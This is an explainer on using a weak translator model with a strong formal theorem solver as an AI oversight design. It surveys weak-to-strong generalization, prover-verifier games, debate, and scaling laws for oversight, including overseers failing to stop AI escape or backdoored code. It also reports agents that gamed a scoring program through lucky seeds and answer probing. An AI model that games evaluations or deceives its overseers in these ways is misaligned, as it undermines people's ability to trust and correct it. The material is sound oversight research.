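Experts did the same for a more important result. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a 1946 Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. A companion paper with comments from nine mathematicians presented a streamlined human version of the proof. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. These experts understood a proof that nobody had found in 80 years, so an explainer can be much weaker than the solver at finding proofs. However, they had expert knowledge that a small translator is likely to lack.

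### The 722 manuscripts

Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without this kind of human work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the zeta function paper for readability, and that OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data.

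Experts' reactions to the writing varied. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI junk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical and noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

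More than half of the main results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them, so readers needed the prose to judge whether the results were correct as well as to understand them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

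The model that produced these texts is one of the strongest general models, so its explanations probably aren't poor because it lacks ability. It was prompted to resolve each problem and present a full solution, which is a different task from teaching someone the idea. A strong translator would therefore also need training or instructions to write for the reader.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

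Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged these later solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training.

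The remedy was a game between two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a small "verifier" learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains again on a mixture that includes these new solutions, and the next round begins. In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, the verifier accepts them all, and no prover of the same kind can make it accept an incorrect one.

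By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the starting model's, and the prover got more answers right. But it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this gap the legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. One of them translated words into equations incorrectly, which is the same kind of mistake as a misformalization.

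The game worked when the verifier had used between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. At a ten-thousandth, the game's training became unstable. Training with a much weaker reader can therefore make a strong writer clearer, but this result doesn't show how weak the writer can be.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to rewrite the first one's solutions. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, using a fixed solver and a separate translator. The solver answered 57.0% of school problems correctly, and the translator's versions were correct 56.9% of the time. A single model that played their variant of the original game scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee caution that it might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution. Separating the jobs suits the translator-and-solver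 design because the solver can write proofs of any length, however ugly, without losing accuracy to make them readable.

The result is weaker evidence of the quality of the translations. A translation counted as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's, even if the steps before it had changed completely, and the translator could copy that answer from its prompt. In one example, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator correctly calculated 42 and 126, then wrote "Answer: 168" without adding them. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

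Their translator was also no smaller than their solver. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. The translator was weaker in one sense, since it was never trained to solve the problems and the starting model solves only 9.6% of them by itself. But the solver's training adjusted only a very small add-on, so it may mainly have brought out arithmetic that the starting model already knew. The translator would have had the same knowledge.

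### Chess concepts without words

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or language. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four top grandmasters some of what it had learned.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that correspond to strategic ideas, then searched for positions in which each idea affects the choice of move. They kept an idea only if it was new compared with human play and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions. Four grandmasters first tried some of the positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better after studying the moves, but four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the ideas and how much from practice.

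In this experiment, mathematical analysis selected the examples and the grandmasters worked out what the examples had in common. No language model explained anything. A weak translator could similarly give a mathematician several small cases of a theorem, with the solver's treatment of each. This would shift some of the required understanding from the translator to the mathematician. A grandmaster can see why a strange move is good after a few examples, but a beginner may not. The method also required access to AlphaZero's internals, and a chess position is far easier to take in than a long formal proof.

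### Fluent and wrong

An explanation can read well and still be wrong, even when it comes with a valid Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A false proof relies on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the false proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, so the valid formal proof it returned did not confirm the English argument.

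The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof is similar. At one point, the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean result needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so the paper's bound is stronger than the one proved in Lean. Another bound differs in both its formula and its method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't support the paper's bounds, not that the bounds are false.

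In the translator-and-solver design, the translation runs from Lean to English, but the same mismatch can occur. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the English follows the formal proof. A weak translator might misread a step, and a strong one might replace it with a more familiar argument that fails.

### How to test an explanation

A good explanation lets the reader predict facts it doesn't state. From the rule about carries, the reader can predict that 2 divides 14!/(7!·7!) three times, because adding 111 + 111 in binary produces three carries. The number is 3,432, or 8 × 429, so the prediction is right. The false factorization fails the same kind of test at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 but the supposed factors multiply to −1. An ordinary program could run many such tests before the user sees the explanation. A weak translator could pass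 them on elementary claims, and could correct itself when it fails. However, a claim can be true in every case and still be irrelevant to why the theorem holds.

To test whether an explanation follows the original proof, the translator can write each step of the explanation as a formal statement. The solver then proves these statements, and another program checks which ones the original proof uses. The statements must stay fixed once the solver starts work, because otherwise the system could quietly repair a false one, as Astra did with the polynomial. A weak translator can do this if the steps use definitions from a library, but every step is another chance for a misformalization. A list of correct steps may also be hard to follow. Sothanaphan's table makes his write-up easy to compare with the Lean file, but the reader learns the idea from the prose about carries.

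A harder test is to change the problem. The translator could predict what happens if we drop an assumption or strengthen a bound, and the solver could try to prove or disprove the prediction. Tao's remark about larger gaps is a prediction of this kind. A superhuman solver suits this test because it can settle many such questions without any knowledge of people. A translator that had only paraphrased the proof would probably do badly, because the predictions depend on which steps could tolerate the change.

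The most demanding test is whether readers can solve a related problem that they couldn't solve before. Some readers would get the explanation and others only the theorem and its Lean proof, since a brilliant reader may succeed without the explanation. To pass, the translator has to identify the idea that carries over to other problems, which may require an expert's knowledge of the field. Even that may not be enough if the solver has used an idea that no human has had. None of the studies here varied the translator's strength while keeping the solver and the readers the same, so the ability this test requires is still unknown.

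## What do experiments with weak supervisors and strong models show?

Several research groups have paired weak models with much stronger ones to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiments measured how results change with the capability gap, but did not use formal solvers.

### Training on a weaker model's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. In nearly every case the student did better than its supervisor, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization.

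They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best score the student could have reached. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak-to-strong" is the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only equals its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

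The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Results differed greatly between the three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student grew | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-way language questions | Above 0.2 with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
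| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 at some small gaps | Fell | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

On the language questions, the confidence reward raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student.

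Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Suppose the task is to recognize favourable film reviews, and 30% of the labels are wrong at random. A strong model can already tell praise from complaint, and no other simple rule fits the labels as well, so training will tend to settle on that distinction. But if the supervisor consistently mistakes sarcasm for praise, the strong model may learn to do the same.

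The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

Predicting people's preferences is the closest of the three tasks to judging what someone wants, and it gave the worst results. The extra training on conversations, without people's preferences, added only 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR.

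### Newer methods and models

Discarding labels that are probably wrong can improve a student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether each of the weak model's answers was right. They then trained the student only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability.

On general-knowledge questions, the weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6%. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, reached 87.1% with the filtered labels and 87.0% with correct ones, which gives a PGR of 1 by Burns and colleagues' formula. But Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% before training on any labels, which is already equivalent to a PGR of 0.78. Most of the measured PGR therefore reflects ability the student had before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained student. On that scale,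 random weak labels give 87% of the benefit of correct ones, and filtered labels give all of it.

In chess, a Qwen3-14B student scored 44% when trained on filtered labels and 40% when trained on an equal number of correct solutions. The filter had mostly selected easier puzzles, and some of the moves that the answer key counted as wrong were stronger than the official ones. The largest OLMo2 student, however, scored only 42% with filtered labels and 55% with correct ones. The filter also needs training examples with known answers. These can come from a different dataset, but the filter became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

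The highest PGR for predicting people's preferences came from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak supervisor and a model with 4 billion as the student. Two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

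That result has not carried over well to other settings. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematical answers and program code, but another of their methods failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a third method with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the program that scored them. Some picked lucky random seeds, and some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect tuning to that test.

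Students still regularly outperform weak teachers, and newer methods can close most of the gap on some tasks. The most recent students in these two studies are Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so neither study shows how training on weak labels would affect a model like GPT-6 Astra.

### What the student must already know

A student model that scores 60% by itself can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge explains this, using 12 pairs of open models. If the teacher and student know different things, the student can learn from the teacher's correct labels without losing what it already knew. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical model of this, in which the teacher supplies a specialized skill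 and the student's earlier training supplies harder, more general ones.

Most of the student's contribution comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pre-training a student needs. They took saved copies of two language models from throughout pre-training, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy to predict which replies people find more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a weaker model with about 1 billion parameters. Early copies, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the weaker model. Later copies did, and then their scores levelled off.

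Yao and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of the process, in which ρ measures how closely the main pattern in the pre-training data matches what the student should learn. In simulations, the student outperformed its teacher only when ρ was above a threshold. When ρ is 0, pre-training is no better than a random starting point. With the amount of data the analysis assumes, a student starting there can't learn a difficult concept even from correct labels. But other theoretical work has found special cases where a student can outperform its teacher without pre-training.

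Pre-training also has to be on the right subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models whose pre-training suited mathematics and science learned to reason in those fields from weak supervision. They failed on graph problems, and Llama models failed in all three fields.

### Faulty labels and faulty questions

Weak-to-strong training fits the strong model to labels that contain the weak model's errors. In the translator-and-solver design, the solver learns from the kernel's verdicts, which are correct under the technical assumptions in Lean's manual. The translator's errors appear only in the questions the solver receives.

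In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, weak labels held the large models back. AlphaZero avoided that problem because it learned from the outcomes of its own games. The kernel gives a solver a similar signal, which protects it from learning the translator's mistakes.

The solver also cannot correct the translator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student's expected advantage over its teacher depends on how much the two disagree. A solver cannot disagree about the question, because the kernel only accepts a proof of the exact statement the translator wrote. Suppose the translator omits the `ℚ` in the Erdős–Straus conjecture. A strong language model trained on such translations might still interpret the problem as being about fractions, but the solver will prove the version in which division drops the remainder.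 If we scored the pair by how often the formal problem matches the request, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0 by design.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that whether a strong enough solver could guess the intended question from the formal text depends on what it has trained on. For a solver that has only seen random formal strings, ρ is presumably high for proofs and close to 0 for what people mean. A solver trained on Mathlib has seen many statements that people considered worth proving, so it might treat a conjecture about 4/n with the remainder dropped as unusual. AlphaProof's solver, which began as a language model, could perhaps infer more of what people mean. But training on Mathlib or starting from a language model gives the solver more information about people, which the design is supposed to withhold.

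The findings apply better to the translator, because it is a pre-trained language model and its developers will have to train it on labels from imperfect reviewers. If the reviewers' mistakes are scattered, the translator may become more accurate than the reviewers. This doesn't necessarily require a very large model, since Yao and colleagues' student models had only about 7 billion parameters. However, predicting which reply is more helpful is probably much easier than knowing that a number theorist means large N.

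Mistakes that all the reviewers share are more dangerous. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on the examples its weak supervisor understands least. For example, if every reviewer overlooks Mathlib's convention for the inverse of a matrix, the translator may learn to overlook it too. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may imitate human supervisors' errors more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated a small model's errors.

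Two of the newer methods could help the translator. A filter like the one from Uzunoğlu and colleagues could use the translator's internal activity to flag statements that are probably unfaithful, though they did not test this on formal statements. Weak models can also help by writing criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave better answers after revising them using comments from the smaller Phi-4-mini, though poor comments helped less. A translator could use such comments, unlike a solver that has never seen ordinary language.

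The tasks also differ. Except in the chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues had models choose between given answers, whereas a translator has to write a whole statement. They list complex writing tasks as future research.

### Weak judges of stronger debaters

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single model that may be arguing for the wrong answer.

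Debate usually gives better verdicts than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate with debates than with consultancies, and had particular trouble when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) examined why human judges made mistakes about stories that the debaters knew better than the judges did. In 52% of the mistakes after a consultancy, the judge had not obtained key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistakes after a debate, the honest debater could have used the story's evidence better.

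More skilful debaters need not make the judge's job harder. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training consultants to persuade did not help. But judges did about as well when each side presented its case without seeing the other's, so the benefit may come more from hearing both sides than from the rebuttals.

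Debate seems to help more when the judge is weaker. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 122 billion parameters argued about solutions to programming problems, and a model with 35 billion parameters judged them. Debate beat consultancy by 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions. When a judge as large as the debaters read the same transcripts, the advantage fell to 0.033, mainly because the larger judge could assess the solutions without much help.

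*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether longer debates can make up for a weak judge. A model trained on a judge's verdicts, which came after one speech, after an opponent's reply, or after a further rebuttal. With a weakened judge, each additional speech made the model more accurate, and three speeches brought it almost to the accuracy it reached with a normal judge and two speeches.

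Developers could use debate to check a formal statement, with one model arguing that it matches the request and another looking for differences. The debaters would have to argue about what the user meant, which rules out the solver, so they would be either strong general models or weak ones like the translator. In the Qwen3.5 study, debate seemed to help most when the critic was much more accurate than the judge, so a debate between weak models before an equally weak judge would probably add little. Strong debaters would help more, but the design is meant to avoid using strong general models in this role.

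### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap, using games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They gave each model Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. An overseer with score E_G beats an opponent with score E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

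The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly.

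Suppose the overseer has general ability g and its opponent has g + Δ. In the rising part, their scores in the game are a + m_G·g and b + m_H·(g + Δ), so the opponent's lead is

(b − a) + (m_H − m_G)·g + m_H·Δ.

The gap Δ appears only in the last term. How much it lowers the overseer's chances depends on m_H, which measures how much general ability improves the opponent's play. If m_H is 0, the gap has no effect.

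Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each system that passes oversight then oversees a stronger one.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
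| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Stronger debaters did not do better against the judge, so m_H was close to 0, but a judge can be unaffected by the gap and still be unreliable.

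A chain of intermediate models works only if every step succeeds. Three steps that each work 80% of the time, for example, succeed together only 51% of the time. Intermediate models helped the student models in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B rose from 44% to 48% when it learned through a chain of increasingly large models. Engels and colleagues' analysis found that extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, but that a single step is best when the opponent has the advantage over an overseer of equal general ability. Developers could try to build up to a strong translator in this way, but if the method were reliable enough for them to trust that translator, they would have much less need for a weak one.

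The percentages are rough, since the models acted as opponents only because they were prompted to, and Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like in a reply. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played. Stronger models were no better at hiding a working flaw, and won more often only because more of their flaws worked.

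m_H should be 0 for proof checking, because a more capable solver can't get the kernel to accept an invalid proof. This check is also very reliable, unlike debate. When the solver returns a program, the translator or a reviewer therefore only has to look for harmful behaviour that the formal statement allows.

Playing these games well also requires knowing how to deceive. A solver with no model of people would probably play Mafia or Wargames badly, however strong it is at mathematics. A strong general model used as the translator could be much better at both, and Engels and colleagues' estimates for these games suggest that overseers 400 points weaker would seldom stop it if it turned against them.

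## Does a weak translator limit what a strong solver can deliver?

A solver can only help with requests that reach it as faithful formal statements, so a weak translator can waste much of a strong solver's ability. A simple model gives a sense of how much. Let s be the share of requests that the translator states faithfully, p the share of those that the solver settles, and x the share of settled requests for which the translator turns the result into something the person can use. The share of all requests that end in a useful answer is then

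s · p · x.

If s is 0.4, p is 0.9 and x is 0.8 (invented numbers), 29% of requests end in a useful answer. A perfect solver (p = 1) would raise this to only 32%, whereas doubling s would raise it to 58%. Improving the solver helps more when it is the weaker part. People had settled the statements of all 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems before the test began, so s was 1, and GPT-6 Astra's first score of 3% came from a low p.

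*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for s and p, although people did the translating. The *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, published 207 papers from 2020 to mid-2026, and in ten months the team stated the main results of 50 of them in Lean. The statements went onto Lean's public ranking in August 2026, and within seven weeks AI provers had produced formal proofs for 40. So s is 24%, p is 80%, and their product is 19%, which a perfect solver would raise to 24%. All the theorems already had published proofs, so p would be lower for open problems. The team started with the easiest statements but could have written more with more time, so s could rise.

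### Where the model is too simple

The three terms affect one another. A better translator can handle requests that were too hard for the old one, but these may also be harder to solve and to explain. If s doubles to 0.8, but the solver settles only half of the added requests and only half of those answers are usable, the total rises from 29% to 39% rather than doubling to 58%.

In the *Annals* collection, theorems that were harder to state were not clearly harder to prove. Browning and colleagues rated each paper from 1 to 5 by how hard its main result would be to state with the current Mathlib. Provers succeeded on 28 of the 36 statements rated 1, all 11 rated 2, and one of the three rated 3. Some of the easily stated theorems are about finite groups, and their proofs depend on a classification of more than ten thousand pages that nobody has formalized.

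The solver can also raise s, for example by disproving faulty drafts before anyone relies on them. Improving the solver may therefore add more than the three points in the first calculation.

Requests also differ in value. Suppose the translator can state 40 of every 100 requests, each worth 1, and the other 60 are worth 10 each. The system then delivers 4.5% of the total value, and a perfect solver would raise that only to 5%. Weights like these are plausible because people would want a superhuman solver mainly for frontier requests, which are often the hardest to state. The calculation also counts a misstated request as worth nothing, although acting on the answer to the wrong question may leave a person worse off than having no answer.

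x is lower when people want to understand a proof than when they only need to know that the theorem is true. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called First Proof, whose third round gave AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The best system passed the correctness threshold on nine of them but received full marks for exposition on only four. It wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and a formal solver's proofs would probably be harder to make readable.

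Counting settled statements can also exaggerate how many useful answers people get. AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these come from seven problems, and that the results unambiguously resolve only four. For the other three, the system settled some parts of the problem, a variant, or particular readings of an ambiguous word.

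### Sampling many statements

The easiest way to raise s is to let the translator try several times. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being faithful, at least one of three will be faithful 78% of the time, which is almost the doubled s in the first calculation. But the attempts may not be independent. If the translator always succeeds on the same 40% of requests and always fails on the rest, three attempts still give 40%. Retrying can fix careless slips, such as a misplaced bracket, because they vary from one attempt to the next, but a translator that has never learned a field's conventions will probably go wrong every time.

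The faithful statement also has to be picked out from the candidates. Choosing the first one the solver proves is a bad rule, because a statement with a dropped condition is often easier to prove. The solver can instead group the candidates by trying to prove them equivalent, though such checks need precautions. The person might then have to choose between two meanings instead of ten Lean texts. This works if the translator can explain the difference and the person can tell which meaning they intended.

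If the solver attempts every candidate statement, ten candidates could cost $3,000 for one request at the FrontierMath Erdős limit of $300 per attempt. Sampling is therefore best for familiar subjects in which the translator makes occasional mistakes. It helps little with requests that need definitions or knowledge the translator lacks.

### Reusing statements and asking experts

Once people have written and vetted a statement, any solver can use it without further translation, so the same collection yields more answers as solvers improve. *Formal Conjectures* includes a frozen set of 100 open problems so that different systems can attempt the same statements. Of these, 17 have since been reclassified as solved, although three turned out to be already settled in the literature.

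Someone must still write, review and maintain the statements. By October 2026, Browning and colleagues had counted 511 corrections of misformalizations in the Formal Conjectures repository, well above the 291 reported in the library's own paper. In engineering, experts could write specifications with blanks for a weak translator to fill in. For railway signalling, for example, the translator would only have to supply the track layout. This kind of reuse doesn't help with new kinds of request, and it isn't worth the effort for requests that nobody will make again.

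Experts can also write the statements for their own requests, but this is slow, and experts make mistakes too. In the *Annals* project, a team of seven wrote about five statements a month. After reviewing all 50 statements in depth, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The models found mistakes in the formalization of 11. For another seven, they found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems gives an upper bound containing the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2.

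The auditors were strong general models, which the translator-and-solver design tries to avoid relying on. But they only looked for errors and tested special cases, and people reviewed their findings before accepting any change. This role is much safer than writing the statement for each request, because a person can often confirm a reported error without trusting the model that found it.

Even experts can't state results that their library doesn't support. The team stated results from 8 of the 13 combinatorics papers but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations, and none of the 16 on Lie groups and other topological groups. Browning and colleagues write that theorems in several areas, including Riemannian geometry, are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present. The team also sometimes had to ask a paper's authors what they meant. For example, papers don't always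 specify whether a "solution" of a differential equation must satisfy it at every point or only in some weaker sense. Relying on experts also leaves out people who need an answer outside their own field and can't find a specialist to state the question.

### Choosing questions that are easy to state

Another option is to ask only questions that a modest translator can state. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Google DeepMind researchers had taken 2,649 open conjectures from it and prompted Gemini to pick 500 that looked interesting and suitable for automatic proof. A Gemini-based agent then stated them in Lean. The conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which keeps the risk of misformalization fairly low.

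Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures in the final set (30%) with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Its successes cost about $10 on average. When Adamczewski raised the limit to $200 on a random sample of 100 conjectures, the best model settled 44%.

Some of these successes may be spurious. People had reviewed the 44 conjectures that DeepMind's earlier system settled and found no misformalizations, but Adamczewski did not check the rest. He thinks it likely that some are misstated, and that misstated conjectures are easier to settle.

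This approach is cheap, but it gives up much of the value. Gemini's instructions excluded famous open problems. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, and one mathematician proposed 37% of the whole set. Adamczewski calls the conjectures' mathematical significance uncertain. The FrontierMath Erdős problems were also fairly easy to state, but the best model at first settled only 3% of them. The comparison is rough because the models and budgets differ, but it suggests that cheap successes come mostly from problems few people have tried to solve.

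The approach also excludes whole subjects. Anyone who wants a bracket or a drug cannot replace that request with a question about whole numbers.

### Letting the solver write definitions and statements

The solver is much stronger than the translator, so it could write the difficult formal text instead. Whether this is safe depends on which text it writes.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people specify only the final theorems and language-model agents write everything between the axioms and those targets. One agent drafts a chain of intermediate statements, others prove them, and another repairs any that turn out to be wrong. A separate reviewer, which cannot edit anything, first compares each Lean target with the theorem people specified, so that the agents don't spend hours on a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In three runs, the system proved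 all seven target theorems from two recent papers, with 258 theorems and lemmas in total.

As with the new definitions inside AutoformBench's proofs, nobody has to check that these intermediate statements are faithful. The solver can write any number of lemmas and auxiliary definitions, provided the target does not depend on them.

Definitions that the target does depend on are different, because they determine what the question means. Suppose the translator can't define "a polynomial with odd coefficients" and instead tells the solver that 3x² + 5x + 1 qualifies and 2x + 1 does not. The solver might return "a polynomial whose highest power has an odd coefficient". This fits both examples but also admits x² + 2x + 1, which has an even coefficient. If the solver's training rewards it for settling problems, it may learn to choose whichever definition makes the problem easiest. The kernel will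 accept a valid proof under any of these definitions, so an untrusted system will have decided what the person asked.

A safer procedure has the solver return two definitions that fit the examples, along with a case on which they disagree, such as x² + 2x + 1. The translator then asks the person whether that case should count. The solver never sees the original request, and the person decides what it means. But the person must be able to judge the case, which is easy for a polynomial and much harder for an unfamiliar object in frontier research. Each answer also gives the solver a little information about what people want, so developers should keep these answers out of its training.

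Jiang and colleagues describe Theo, a system that turns research papers into Lean. When a paper uses a concept that Mathlib lacks, Theo writes a definition and lemmas to test it. It can do this because it reads the paper, whereas a solver that sees only formal problems has no comparable source for what the concept should mean.

The solver could also propose entire questions. Jiang and colleagues cite STP, a system that alternates between proposing theorems and trying to prove them, which gives it an endless supply of practice problems. They note that a valid statement need not be useful or new. A solver could rank its proposals by formal measures, such as how much a lemma shortens other proofs. This might well turn up mathematics that people value, but the solver couldn't identify which theorem would help a railway engineer.

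The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed giving a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, without any outside data or theory, to see how far it can get without human ideas. Jiang and colleagues do not report that anyone has tried this. A success would suggest that a solver can invent deep concepts itself, but a person would still have chosen the question.

To propose statements that fit people's requests, the solver would have to read those requests or learn from people's approval of its proposals. Either would teach it about people, and learning from approval would also train it to propose statements that reviewers like. The solver would then become the strong general model that the design was meant to avoid. Developers could instead have a frontier language model write the statement for every new request, but then the translator would no longer be weak.

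### An oracle that only proves theorems

Some critics doubt that even a perfect solver of this kind would be worth much. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. She ends up with a system that may only write proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a single 1 or 0.

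Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that in his own field, the theory of safe AI, it is rare to know exactly which theorem you want but not whether it is true. Most of the work is thinking up the theorems. He guesses that such an oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month.

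Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems itself. Bob replies that this would give it many more ways to influence what people build, such as hiding a dangerous flaw in a proposed design for an AI. This is the same danger as letting the solver write the target statement, but with higher stakes.

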